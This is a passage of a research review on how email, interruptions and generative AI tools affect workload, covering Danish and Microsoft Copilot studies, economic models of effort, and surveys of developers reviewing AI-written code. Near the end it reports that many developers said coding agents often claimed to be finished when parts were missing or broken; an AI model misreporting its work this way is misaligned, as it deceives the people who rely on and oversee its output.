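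*Email Load, Workload Stress and Desired Email Load* suggests that stressed employees may come to see email itself as the problem. If their stress comes from elsewhere, they may want less email but be no better off when they receive less. Developers could easily make the same mistake with AI tools. One who had too much to do before the tool arrived may blame the stream of generated code, and another may overlook that code and blame the deadline.

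### An experiment with interrupted work

Experiments can separate the effect of interruptions from that of a heavy workload. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) asked 48 people, mostly German university students, to play a human resources manager just back from holiday. In each of three rounds, participants had to answer 12 emails as quickly, correctly and politely as possible. One round had no interruptions. In the other two, a "supervisor" phoned or instant-messaged them about every two minutes, with questions related to the emails in one round and on unrelated topics in the other.

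| Average | No interruptions | Related questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the emails | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Errors | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Stress (1–20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (1–20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Time pressure (1–20) | 11.0 | 12.7 | 12.2 |
| Effort (1–20) | 9.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

In a study by Mark and colleagues, people finished their emails about 10% faster when someone kept interrupting them, with no significant difference in errors or politeness. These times exclude the interruptions, so the whole session did not necessarily end sooner. The researchers think people sped up to make up for the time they knew they would lose.

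Shorter emails explain part of the gain, but people also seem to have worked slightly faster. Dividing the words by the minutes gives 16.6 words a minute without interruptions, 17.2 with related questions and 17.6 with unrelated ones.

The experiment comes close to showing work intensification directly, because people doing the same task reported more effort and much more stress when interrupted, while their output hardly suffered. A manager who saw only the emails and how long they took would conclude that interruptions improve performance.

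The topic of the question made no difference to how long the emails took. Office workers in an earlier field study had said that interruptions about their current task were helpful and that only unrelated ones were disruptive. The experiment suggests that a related question can feel more useful than an unrelated one but disrupt work just as much.

A session of about 20 minutes can't show whether people get used to interruptions or wear themselves out. Answering a routine email is also much easier to resume than debugging. Perlow's engineers could not make up for lost time by writing shorter programs, so they worked into the evening. The safest conclusion is that people can compensate for interruptions for a while by working harder, at least when the task is simple and they can shorten it a little.

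In the Gallup interview *Too Many Interruptions at Work*, Mark described following 36 managers, analysts, software developers and other office staff for three days and timing everything they did. They were as likely to interrupt themselves as to be interrupted by other people. If that is typical, a quiet morning would prevent only about half of the interruptions, even if everyone respected it.

### Changing the rules for a whole team

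Chamakiotis, van Zoonen and Lee (2025), in *Managing Email Boundaries in a Boundaryless World*, argue that the usual advice to check email less often or stop sending it after hours treats only the symptoms. They compare email to a common pasture, where each herder gains by adding another animal until the grass runs out. With email, the shared resource is other people's attention. Someone who emails at midnight enjoys the flexibility but uses up some of their colleagues' attention.

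If shared expectations cause the problem, changing them for everyone at once should help, even if people keep their phones. Leslie Perlow and Mazmanian studied such a change at an elite consulting firm. *Rethinking 'reachability'* describes the rule, which gave each member of a project team one evening a week without work emails or calls.

The consultants resisted at first. Even a compulsory evening off can damage the reputation of a consultant known for always being available. But successful teams learned to cover for whoever was away and planned their tasks together. They also talked more openly, which built trust. The firm later introduced the scheme internationally.

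The rule made two changes that an individual can't easily make alone. A colleague was ready to deal with the client, so being out of reach did less harm. Everyone also knew in advance whose evening off it was, so silence no longer looked like a lack of commitment. Mazmanian said that some participants saw the benefits only after being forced to disconnect.

This is encouraging evidence, but the account comes from one of the researchers involved and concentrates on teams where the scheme worked. A consulting firm would be unlikely to extend a scheme that clients disliked, so its spread suggests that consultants could take one evening off a week without upsetting clients. It doesn't show that they worked fewer hours overall, because they could have moved the work to other evenings.

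Some governments have tried to limit after-hours work contact by law. France introduced a right to disconnect in 2016. Australian workers may now refuse to deal with work email outside their agreed hours, and employers who don't comply face penalties of up to AU$93,900. Chamakiotis and colleagues consider such laws ineffective because the laws punish people and remove flexibility that many jobs need. For instance, when a team is spread across America, Europe and Australia, it is always night for some members while others are working.

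Their objection is stronger against a ban on sending messages than against a right to ignore them, because under that right a colleague in Sydney can write at any time and a colleague in Madrid can answer in the morning. They offer no measurements of what people did before and after the laws, so their verdict rests on reasoning about the laws' expected effects. Yates suggested a gentler rule for firms, under which an insomniac may write emails at 3 a.m. but should hold them until 7 a.m.

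Team rules seem to work better than individual restraint, as the payoff example predicts. The engineer who saved up his questions on his own only annoyed his team leader, but during quiet time all his colleagues were supposed to save up theirs too. A rule still needs someone with authority to keep it worth following. The consulting firm adopted its scheme as policy and tried to build a culture that respected people who set limits.

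At the printer company, managers brought quiet time back a year after the launch, this time to rescue a late product. Quiet time failed, and engineers told Perlow that nobody had any incentive to observe it. But two years after the launch, managers were still checking up on the engineers less often than before the trial.

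## Where the time saved by generative AI went, 2022–2026

Mobile email helped professionals deal with messages faster, but it also brought more work into their evenings. Generative AI began to save time for many more people after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

The best evidence on how workers used the time they saved comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed about 25,000 workers in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers came from 11 occupations, including software development, marketing, accounting and teaching, in which chatbots can save time on at least one task.

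### A small saving that mostly went to other tasks

Humlum and Vestergaard asked how often people used chatbots for work and how much time they saved on the days they did. They converted the answers into a share of working time, counting a saving of 15 to 60 minutes, for example, as 37.5 minutes. For someone who works eight-hour days, that is 7.8% of working time if they use a chatbot daily and 1.6% if they use one once a week. The average among everyone who had ever used a chatbot at work was 3.0%, or 72 minutes in a 40-hour week.

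| Occupation | Hours saved | Other tasks | Same tasks | More breaks | More leisure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 occupations | 3.0% | 84.7% | 29.4% | 7.2% | 5.8% |
| Software developers | 5.6% | 83.7% | 36.8% | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Marketing professionals | 6.1% | 85.8% | 33.7% | 8.7% | 7.9% |
| Teachers | 0.7% | 84.5% | 15.2% | 9.5% | 4.3% |

The last four columns give the share of people who used their saved time in each way, among those who saved any. The shares add up to more than 100% because people could give several answers. Someone who spent 55 saved minutes on other tasks and five on a longer coffee break would count under both. Fortune (2025) reported that workers put more than 80% of their saved time into other tasks, but the survey counted people, not minutes, so it can't support that figure. Even so, at least 87% of those who saved time used none of it for extra breaks or leisure.

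Humlum told Fortune that most earlier research had focused on the occupations with the largest time savings, which helps explain why his average is so low. He also said that the value of writing an email faster depends on whether the next task is productive.

Surveyed software developers estimated that they saved about two and a quarter hours in a 40-hour week. METR's first trial showed that such estimates can be very wrong. The survey also predates the wide use of coding agents, so it describes developers who asked a chatbot for help and provides little evidence about those who hand over whole tasks.

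### New tasks and unchanged hours

Some of the other work existed only because of AI. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 8% of users had taken on new kinds of tasks because of them, and 5% did more of their existing tasks. Where employers encouraged chatbot use, provided a chatbot or offered training, about 17% of users had new tasks.

About 35% of the new AI-related tasks consisted of checking the chatbot's output or making sure its use followed ethical and legal rules. Another 26% involved fitting AI into existing work. Software developers, for example, described giving coding assistants feedback and examples from their own projects.

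Chatbots also created work for people who didn't use them. Among teachers who didn't use chatbots, 10% reported new work, mostly because their students used them. A student who has a chatbot write an essay saves time, but the teacher then has to spend time working out who wrote it. Measuring only the student's time would overstate the saving.

People who saved more time were also more likely to report new tasks. This is consistent with new tasks filling the saved time, but enthusiastic users may also notice more time savings and more new tasks.

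Humlum and Vestergaard compared the hours and pay of chatbot users with those of similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than non-users, but this gap reflected selection, since they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed. The two groups' earnings and recorded hours did not diverge after the release, and by the end of 2024 the data ruled out average effects larger than 2%. Chatbots had no effect on earnings even among people who used them daily or saved more than an hour on the days they used them, and 97.7% of users said that chatbots had not changed their pay.

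Chatbot users were somewhat more likely to change occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other Danish workers'. But people often change occupation for better pay, so this is weak evidence that chatbots raised their earnings.

A limit of 2% is wide compared with a saving of 3%. If users took the whole saving as time off, a 40-hour week would shrink to 38.8 hours. A 2% margin allows anything from 39.2 to 40.8 hours, so R, the share of saved time that goes back into work, could be anywhere from 0.33 to 1.67. Users therefore can't have taken the whole saving as shorter recorded hours, but they could have taken up to two-thirds of it that way, or worked longer than before.

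The records may also miss changes in unpaid time, because they come from the Danish tax authorities and probably track paid hours more closely than hours actually worked. They may show the same hours for a salaried developer who leaves early on Friday and one who works through the evening.

These data also cannot show whether work became more intense during those hours. One-fifth of users said chatbots had increased their job satisfaction, and the share was 30.5% among software developers, so the extra tasks did not obviously make the job worse for them.

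### Less email, but no fewer meetings

An experiment at 66 large companies gives firmer evidence that AI can reduce the time a task takes without increasing the number of tasks. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) followed 7,137 office workers for six months between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of the workers, chosen at random, received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into the programs they already used for email, documents and meetings.

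Microsoft's software recorded when people opened emails, joined meetings and edited documents, so the study did not rely on their memory. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, but the random draw and automatic records limit how much that could have affected the results.

| Hours a week | Before Copilot | Change for everyone given access | Estimated change for regular users |
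|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 11.65 | −1.29 | −3.56 |
| Email outside normal hours | 2.19 | −0.30 | −0.83 |
| Blocks of at least 30 minutes without email | 26.18 | +1.44 | +3.96 |
| Online meetings | 5.22 | +0.08 | +0.19 |
| Work in Word | 1.63 | +0.11 | +0.24 |

The changes in meetings and Word were not statistically significant. Dillon and colleagues estimated that regular users, defined as those who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks, saved 3.6 hours a week. They attributed the whole difference between the two groups to people who became regular users because they had access, so the estimate is too high if occasional users also saved time. The figure of 1.3 hours doesn't depend on this assumption. It is 3.2% of a 40-hour week, very close to the Danish estimate, although it comes from email logs and the Danish estimate comes from people's own guesses.

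Workers with Copilot replied to as many email conversations as their colleagues without it, and slightly sooner, according to *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion report on the experiment. In terms of the accounting identity, the number of tasks stayed the same and the time per task fell.

The drop in email outside normal hours is the best evidence from these studies that AI shortened anyone's working time. The drop was 18 minutes a week across everyone with access and about 50 minutes for regular users, who cut their off-hours email time by more than a third. These amounts are small, but they show that not every minute a tool saves goes back into work.

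It is less clear what happened to the rest. Workers did not write significantly more documents overall or spend more time in meetings, and Dillon and colleagues saw no sign that workers had taken on new responsibilities. But the logs didn't record what the work was about, and the researchers did not report total working hours. Workers could have spent the extra blocks without email on concentrated work, a phone call or a walk. Some of the email saving may also be time that the software did not record, such as when a worker used Copilot's separate chat window to ask what was in her inbox instead of opening the messages.

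Meetings may have stayed the same length because shortening them required everyone's agreement, whereas workers could change how they handled their inboxes on their own. The typical worker with Copilot had only one close colleague who also had it. The companion report suggests another explanation, that Copilot's summaries made meetings more useful and people moved more work into them. Dillon and colleagues think the need to coordinate mattered more, since the kinds of meetings people attended hardly changed.

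The email saving may also not last once most workers have Copilot. When few people can deal with email faster, nobody expects faster replies. If a whole company could deal with ten emails in the time seven used to take, people might write more of them or expect answers sooner, as they did with mobile email. The saving was similar among workers with more Copilot users around them, but even in that group only 37% of close colleagues had access on average. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about a tool's first users, but not about a company where everyone has it.

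### Longer days in American time diaries

Jiang and colleagues found a large change in the opposite direction. They ranked occupations by how much ChatGPT could help with their tasks, using scores that another team had produced by having a language model judge task descriptions. They then used American time diaries from 2022 and 2023 to compare an occupation a quarter of the way up the ranking with one three-quarters of the way up. Between the two years, weekly working time rose by 3.75 hours more in the higher-ranked occupation, and leisure fell by 3.85 hours more.

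The full sample contains diaries from 124,385 people between 2004 and 2023, but this result uses only 8,148 of them. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9 to 6.6 hours, so the size of the increase is much less certain than the figure of 3.75 suggests. When Jiang and colleagues divide the sample, the estimate is 8.9 hours in jobs that ChatGPT complements best and 4.5 in the rest, both larger than the estimate for both groups combined. This can happen when each group has its own set of statistical controls, but it still casts some doubt on the estimate.

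An increase of 3.75 hours is also hard to believe as an effect of using ChatGPT. Dillon and colleagues cite a national survey in which 24% of American workers had used generative AI at work by August 2024, well after the diaries end. A generous assumption is that use in 2023 was 30 percentage points higher in the more exposed occupation. If AI changed only its users' hours, each user would then have had to work 12.5 hours longer a week to produce the 3.75-hour gap. At the bottom of the confidence interval, each would have had to work three hours longer, which is conceivable. Non-users' hours could also have changed, for instance if their employers expected them to keep up.

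The pandemic may also have still been distorting working hours. Jobs that ChatGPT can help with are mostly desk jobs, and many of these had moved home in 2020. Jiang and colleagues allow for anything that affected a whole industry or state in a given year, such as a recovery in hotels, but they can't rule out a change that affected a hotel's accountants differently from its cleaners. Their comparison also covers only one year on each side of ChatGPT's release, so it can't show whether the gap was already growing. Humlum and Vestergaard could follow their workers month by month from 2021.

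The average counts unemployed people under their most recent occupation. If more desk workers found jobs in 2023, average working time would rise even if nobody's workday got longer. Jiang and colleagues got similar results when they left out the unemployed, but they report this check for the full 20-year sample, not for the comparison around ChatGPT's release.

That longer sample doesn't depend on a single year, but it measures something else. The researchers ranked occupations by their exposure to AI, using a language model to compare each occupation's tasks with about 9,000 heavily cited AI patents. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure was associated with 2.25 more hours of work a week. The most exposed occupations included computer managers and management analysts, while dancers, barbers and meat packers were near the bottom. Managers may work longer than barbers for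 many reasons unrelated to AI. When the researchers controlled for permanent differences between occupations, the estimate fell to 1.15 hours.

Patents also show what someone invented, not what workers used. The influential patents in the sample include automatic text completion from 2002, a personalised news feed from 2010 and touchscreen gestures from 2013. The longer result is therefore better evidence about two decades of computing than about generative AI.

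The main sample excludes the technology industry rather than technology jobs, so it includes programmers at banks but not those at software companies.

Another American study found the opposite. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) cites work by Dominski and Lee, who used the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of employment. They found that rising AI exposure went with shorter hours and lower employment. Like the team behind the previous study, they inferred exposure from people's occupations.

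The Danish study asked people whether they used AI, so it is better evidence of whether AI was involved. The diaries include unpaid evening work, which makes them a better measure of how long people worked. Even so, a rise of several hours a week would be hard to reconcile with the Danish records unless almost all of it was unpaid or the American labour market is very different.

### Why AI might lengthen the working day

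Jiang and colleagues explain longer days with a standard economic model of a worker whose employer can see output but not effort. Output also depends partly on luck. The worker receives a fixed sum plus a share of the output, and chooses

effort = βγ/k

where β is the worker's share, γ is how much output a unit of effort produces, and k measures how fast extra effort becomes unpleasant. Suppose k and γ are both 1 and the worker's share is a half. Effort is then 0.5. If AI makes each unit of effort 20% more productive and nothing else changes, it rises to 0.6, because stopping early now costs the worker more.

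AI can also raise effort by improving monitoring. Workers dislike pay that depends on luck, so an employer who measures performance badly has to keep β low. With better measurement, the employer can tie more pay to output. If β rises from 0.5 to 0.7 in the example, effort rises from 0.6 to 0.84.

Workers with enough bargaining power to demand a good share of the productivity gains from generative AI become better off and may choose to take some of that benefit as leisure. Workers who have few other potential employers get less of the gains, so they have less reason to cut their hours.

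There is some evidence for the productivity explanation. Jiang and colleagues had a language model judge whether each patent would help people in an occupation or replace them. As an occupation moved from the 25th to the 75th percentile for helpful patents, its weekly hours rose by about 1.3 and its hourly wages by about 2%. If AI had mostly replaced people's effort, we would expect wages to stagnate or fall. However, the Danish users' pay did not change, even when they thought they had become much more productive.

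To test monitoring, Jiang and colleagues used the sudden move to remote work in 2020. Among employees who could work from home, those in jobs more suited to AI surveillance, by the same difference in ranking, worked about 2.2 hours longer a week afterwards. The self-employed, who have no employer to watch them, showed no such increase. However, the researchers again used a language model to rate which jobs were suited to surveillance, and they did not observe whether employers used it. Jobs that are easy to monitor remotely may also have changed in other ways during the pandemic.

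In most places, a move up the ranking for helpful patents was associated with about two more hours of work. The estimate was 2.9 hours lower where employers had the most vacancies relative to staff, and so had to compete hardest for workers. The increase therefore disappeared in those places, and hours may even have fallen slightly. If workers' bargaining power explains the difference, the same coding tool could lengthen the day in a weak job market and leave it unchanged when developers can easily move to another company.

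### Why AI might reduce effort

Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, instead assume that AI reduces the effort needed for acceptable work more than the effort needed for careful work. For example, a chatbot can produce a passable report in a minute, but someone who wants a reliable one still has to check the facts and think about the reader. This assumption is roughly the reverse of effort-biased technical change, which favours people who work hard.

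In their model, a careful worker always succeeds, while a careless one succeeds only some of the time. The employer sees the result but not the care, and can't fine a worker who fails. To get careful work, the employer therefore has to pay enough for success to make carelessness a bad gamble. If w is the pay for success, q is a careless worker's chance of success, and c(H) and c(L) are the costs to the worker of high and low effort, the worker will be careful only if

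w − c(H) ≥ qw − c(L)

which means that w must be at least (c(H) − c(L))/(1 − q). Pay must therefore rise when the gap between the two costs widens, even if both kinds of work have become easier.

Suppose success is worth 100 to the employer, a careless worker succeeds 60% of the time, and the worker could gain 5 elsewhere. AI cuts the cost of careful work from 30 to 28 and of careless work from 14 to 4.

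| | Careful job, before AI | Careless job, before AI | Careful job, with AI | Careless job, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average output | 100 | 60 | 100 | 60 |
| Pay needed | 40 | 19 | 60 | 9 |
| Employer's profit | 60 | 41 | 40 | 51 |
| Worker's gain after effort | 10 | 5 | 32 | 5 |

Before AI, the employer earns more by paying 40 for careful work. AI makes every kind of effort easier, but the employer would now have to pay 60 to keep the worker from coasting, so it offers 9 for careless work instead. The worker's gain falls from 10 to 5, and the employer's profit falls from 60 to 51.

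An employer who foresaw this might prefer to keep AI out, but workers can often adopt it on their own. In Denmark, 41% of workers whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots had used one at work. In the model, workers may adopt AI even when the eventual change in their jobs leaves them worse off.

The two models predict opposite changes because they assume different effects of AI on the reward for extra effort. In the model that Jiang and colleagues use, an extra hour with AI produces more, so workers have more reason to put it in. In Fahn and colleagues' model, a little effort already produces something acceptable, so workers have less reason to go further. Jiang and colleagues also expect AI to help employers tell effort from luck, while Fahn and colleagues expect it to make this harder because careless work can look polished.

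Good job options elsewhere also have opposite effects in the two models. They let workers take more leisure in one, but in the other they can preserve careful, well-paid jobs, because an employer who must pay well anyway to keep someone gains less from switching to a careless job. A study comparing workers with strong and weak bargaining power could therefore help distinguish the two explanations, if it measured the quality of their work as well as their hours.

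The evidence for Fahn and colleagues' assumption is indirect so far. They cite experiments in writing and customer support in which weaker performers gained most from AI. But people can perform badly because they lack skill rather than effort, and a tool that helps a hard-working beginner doesn't necessarily reward someone who makes little effort. They also cite a more relevant survey, in which office workers said they put less mental effort into tasks when they used generative AI. Neither finding shows that employers have redesigned jobs around careless work, and the Danish records show no fall in users' pay by the end of 2024.

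Both models could also be right about the same person, because Jiang and colleagues measure effort in hours, while Fahn and colleagues use the word to mean care and judgment. A developer could accept code after a quick glance, finish more tasks and still work until seven because there is always another task to start. A time diary would record her longer hours but not that she was taking less care.

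## Reviewing and supervising AI-written code, 2021–2026

In most software teams, another developer reviews a change before it joins the shared code. A developer who accepts generated code after a quick glance may be leaving the careful reading to that reviewer, so writing code faster can save one person time but create extra work for another.

### From task to release

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes how a change usually reaches users. It starts as an issue, a short description of a bug or a new feature. A developer takes the issue, works on a separate copy of the code and saves the work in small steps called commits. The developer then opens a pull request to tell colleagues that the change is ready. A reviewer reads it and may ask for corrections before someone merges it into the main version. Later, the team packages the merged changes as a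 release with a new version number.

Each generation of AI coding tools has automated more of the development process. GitHub Copilot, launched in June 2022, suggested code as the developer typed. Later agents could edit many files while the developer watched, and some can now turn an issue into a pull request on their own. A person usually still has to review that pull request before it is merged.

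Suppose four developers have 120 hours a week between them for writing and reviewing code. A pull request takes five hours to write and one hour to review, so they finish 20 a week. An agent then cuts the writing time to two hours.

| Case | Hours writing | Hours reviewing | Pull requests written | Pull requests reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent | 100 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Agent, same split of hours | 100 | 20 | 50 | 20 |
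| Agent, more hours for review | 80 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Agent, each review takes two hours | 60 | 60 | 30 | 30 |

If the developers keep dividing their time as before, they write 50 pull requests a week but still review only 20. After four weeks, 120 are waiting, and a new one will wait six weeks for review. Moving time from writing to review clears the queue and doubles the finished work. But if generated code takes twice as long to review, finished work rises by only half, and review takes up half of everyone's time instead of a sixth, though nobody works longer hours in any of these cases.

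Some teams may already be in the situation shown in the last row. Josh King, chief technology officer of the AI company &above, told LeadDev that one of its projects used to have three or four open pull requests and now has more than 20. He thinks review is about half of a developer's job. That is one executive's impression, but larger datasets show a similar bottleneck.

### More code, but little more finished work

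The best evidence from companies comes from Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*. They used records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' activity. The data cover 718 firms and about 300 million work events, including code changes, tasks and calendar entries, between January 2021 and March 2026.

Because the firms adopted AI tools at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare changes in output at firms that had just adopted a tool with changes over the same months at firms that had not. The comparison is valid if output would otherwise have changed similarly in both groups. They argue that the timing of adoption often depended on how long security checks, legal approval and small trials took, which should have little to do with how fast a firm was growing.

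| Change after adoption | AI coding assistants | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |

For assistants, only the rise in commits was statistically significant. All three increases were significant for agents.

Finished work did not rise significantly with either kind of tool. Chen and Stratton counted resolved issues, which firms close once the code is in use, and completed epics, which are whole projects or features. For agents, the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton also found no sign that issues had become larger, which would have meant that the same number represented more work. They checked this with a model that predicted how long an engineer would need for each issue.

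Review seems to explain much of the gap for agents. After firms adopted them, reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The extra comments and revisions suggest that reviewers had more to do on each change. The longer review times alone wouldn't show this, because a pull request can sit untouched for days.

It is harder to tell whether anyone's work intensified. The study found no significant change in employment, but its estimate for engineers rules out only declines of more than 13.8%. A firm with 100 engineers could have lost 13, leaving the others with a larger share of the reviewing. At a firm that kept all its engineers, the hours saved on writing code could have gone into review, unfinished projects or a lighter workload.

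The data also end soon after firms began using agents, so some firms may since have found better ways to organise review. The 12% limit is therefore good evidence about the early effect of agents, but less useful as a forecast.

Demirer and colleagues found the same pattern among more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. Together, autocomplete and both kinds of agent led to about 17 times as many lines of code, 2.8 times as many commits and 2.5 times as many pull requests, but only 30% more releases.

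These increases are much larger than those at the Jellyfish firms. One reason is that Chen and Stratton measured whole firms, including people who may never have opened the tool, while Demirer and colleagues followed individual adopters. Developers on GitHub are also free to start side projects, and the number of projects they worked on rose by half. If some developers adopted an agent because they were about to start a big project, the tool would look more effective than it is. The matching reduces this problem, and there was no sign that adopters' activity was growing faster before they adopted.

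Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. A value this low means that extra code is a poor replacement for the effort needed to turn it into a product. For a single stage in which code C and human effort H have equal weight, finished output Y would be

Y = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

When code (C) and human effort (H) both equal 1, output is 1. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code could raise it by only 26%.

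The small rise in releases does not prove that review is the obstacle. A team that publishes a new version every month may put more changes into each one. Demand can also limit the benefit. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a broad increase in new apps from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not rise. The firms' records are stronger evidence of a review bottleneck because they include the reviews themselves.

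### What METR's trials timed

The trials by METR instead measure how long a developer takes to complete a task. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* covered 246 tasks by 16 developers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although experts in economics and machine learning had predicted that it would shorten them by almost 40%.

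That result is now out of date. The estimates from METR's second trial suggested a speedup, though not a statistically significant one, and they probably understated the gain because developers withheld some tasks from the trial. Some developers also dropped tasks after random assignment, and one finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

METR's latest experiment, the pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026), compared two AI models. Participants had eight hours of active work to make a program for training a model run faster. Those with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot didn't test work without AI, so it can't show how long the task would take that way, but it suggests that estimates of the time saved go out of date quickly.

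None of this measures how much work the tools create for reviewers. In the early-2025 trial, the developers' times included any corrections they made after a review, but not the time the reviewer spent reading. If an agent saved the author an hour but added 40 minutes to the reviewer's reading, the trial would record a saving of an hour, although the team had saved only 20 minutes.

METR's survey of technical workers in early 2026 gives another reason not to equate speed with benefit. The typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. Even the value figures may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

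### Reported and measured mental load

Checking code may be more tiring than writing it, even if it takes less time. Most of the evidence on this comes from developers' reports of their own effort, rather than from measures such as heart rate that don't depend on their judgment.

In *Beyond Productivity* (Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and colleagues, 2026), 21 developers at the software company SAP logged each task they did over four days in the second quarter of 2025. They recorded when it started and ended, whether they had used AI, and how mentally demanding the task was on a seven-point scale. They also wore a wristband that measured heart rate, sweating and skin temperature.

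Developers rated tasks done with AI about one point more demanding than other tasks of the same broad type and length. By the same estimates, a task would have to last almost two and a half hours longer to raise its rating by that much. But the comparison used only three types of task, one of which covered all development work. If developers saved AI for their hardest coding problems, those tasks would have been more demanding even without it.

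The wristband data did little to explain the developers' ratings. Of 11 bodily measures, only variation in skin temperature helped once the researchers had accounted for AI use and the task, and this result disappeared when they grouped the ratings into low, medium and high. Heart rate and sweating also respond to movement, emotion and room temperature, so they may be poor guides to mental effort in a normal workday. The researchers tested whether the signals matched the ratings, not whether AI changed the signals, so the evidence for the one-point difference is still only what developers reported.

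When asked in general, the same developers tended to agree that working with AI took less mental effort. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues suggest that people making an overall judgment remember the most striking or recent occasions. But both answers could be accurate. Suppose a task used to take four hours at a load of 4, and now takes two hours at a load of 5. Multiplying load by hours gives 16 before and 10 now, so the task is less of a burden overall, though each hour is more intense. If the developer fills the other two hours with another task like it, the total becomes 20, and the day is harder than before.

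A later survey fits this distinction between workload and intensity. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Of these users, 83% said agents had reduced their workload, and 72% said tasks took less mental effort. Yet 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding, and half reported both this level of demand and a lighter workload.

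| Supervision activity | Found it very or extremely demanding |
|---|---|
| Reading and checking code the developer did not write | 59% |
| Following changes made in several files or sessions, or by several agents | 58% |
| Not knowing whether the output was correct and complete | 57% |

Developers who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks were also more likely to say that agents had made their work less satisfying. The correlation was moderate (0.34), and causation could run in either direction, because people who dislike the new way of working may find every part of it more tiring. The survey also left out developers who had stopped using agents, and they may have stopped because supervising them was too much trouble.

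Between October 2025 and January 2026, *The Illusion of Relief* (Dasanayake, Mandić and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 44 people working in software development at nine organisations. More than half thought AI saved them at least four hours a week. About a third found writing prompts difficult and slow, and a similar share said that repeated attempts gave them more to review. The researchers concluded that effort had moved from producing code to instructing the tool and checking its output, but they could not tell whether total mental load had gone up or down.

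Time spent checking is easier to measure than effort. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which programmers who used Copilot spent about a fifth of their time verifying its suggestions. That is a substantial share, but the tool in that study suggested code piece by piece, and an agent's output could take more or less time to check.

### Accountability for code someone else wrote

People may check generated code more closely if they will be blamed for its faults. For *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026) interviewed 21 people at a Danish company that makes software for public health, taxation and other regulated services. The company had begun introducing AI about a year earlier.

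One engineer said he had to go through the results "line by line" because he was accountable for them, and felt he worked harder with AI than without it. Another thought the work would go much faster if engineers were not responsible for the code. A third was relieved that AI could propose a solution to a task he did not know how to do, but worried whether he could vouch for it.

The burden was uneven. Alami and colleagues counted how many people in each role brought up a given cost:

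| Role | Anxiety about accountability | Heavier mental load |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineers | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Software architects | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Testers | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Senior managers | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The interviewers asked about concerns and how people were coping, which would have encouraged complaints. The counts also don't measure how severe each person's anxiety was, and the groups other than engineers are very small. Engineers at a game company might worry less, since a bug in a game seldom affects anyone's health or taxes. But the contrast between engineers and senior managers is plausible, because managers who decide to introduce a tool rarely have to read the code it produces.

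### How well the monitoring account fits

Bainbridge described how automation leaves control-room operators to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Supervising a coding agent is similar in some ways. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers watched the agent's output and stepped in when necessary, most often because the agent had misunderstood the task. Some engineers in the Danish study worried about losing their skills. One began each day by coding for a while without AI, which used up some of the time the tool saved.

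But code review differs from watching a control panel. An operator has to respond promptly to an unstable chemical process, whereas a reviewer can leave a pull request until the afternoon, read it twice and run the code. Faults in generated code have also been too common to make reviewers complacent. In the same survey, 41% of respondents said that agents often reported being finished when parts were missing or broken.

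The comparison is closer when an agent asks for permission to act, for instance to run a command or read a file. The developer has to judge the effects in advance, often in the middle of other work, and a command may delete data before anyone reviews the code. Wu and colleagues found that 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all generated code. Some of these approvals were probably reasonable, since many actions are routine and harmless.

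Agents can also do some of the checking, a possibility missing from the control-room account. About half of the developers gave agents a high degree of autonomy in testing, compared with a third in planning. When reviewing generated code, 38% relied on automated tests and 12% on another AI tool. If these checks are good enough, a person doesn't have to read every line, and the queue in the earlier example could shrink without anyone spending more time on review.

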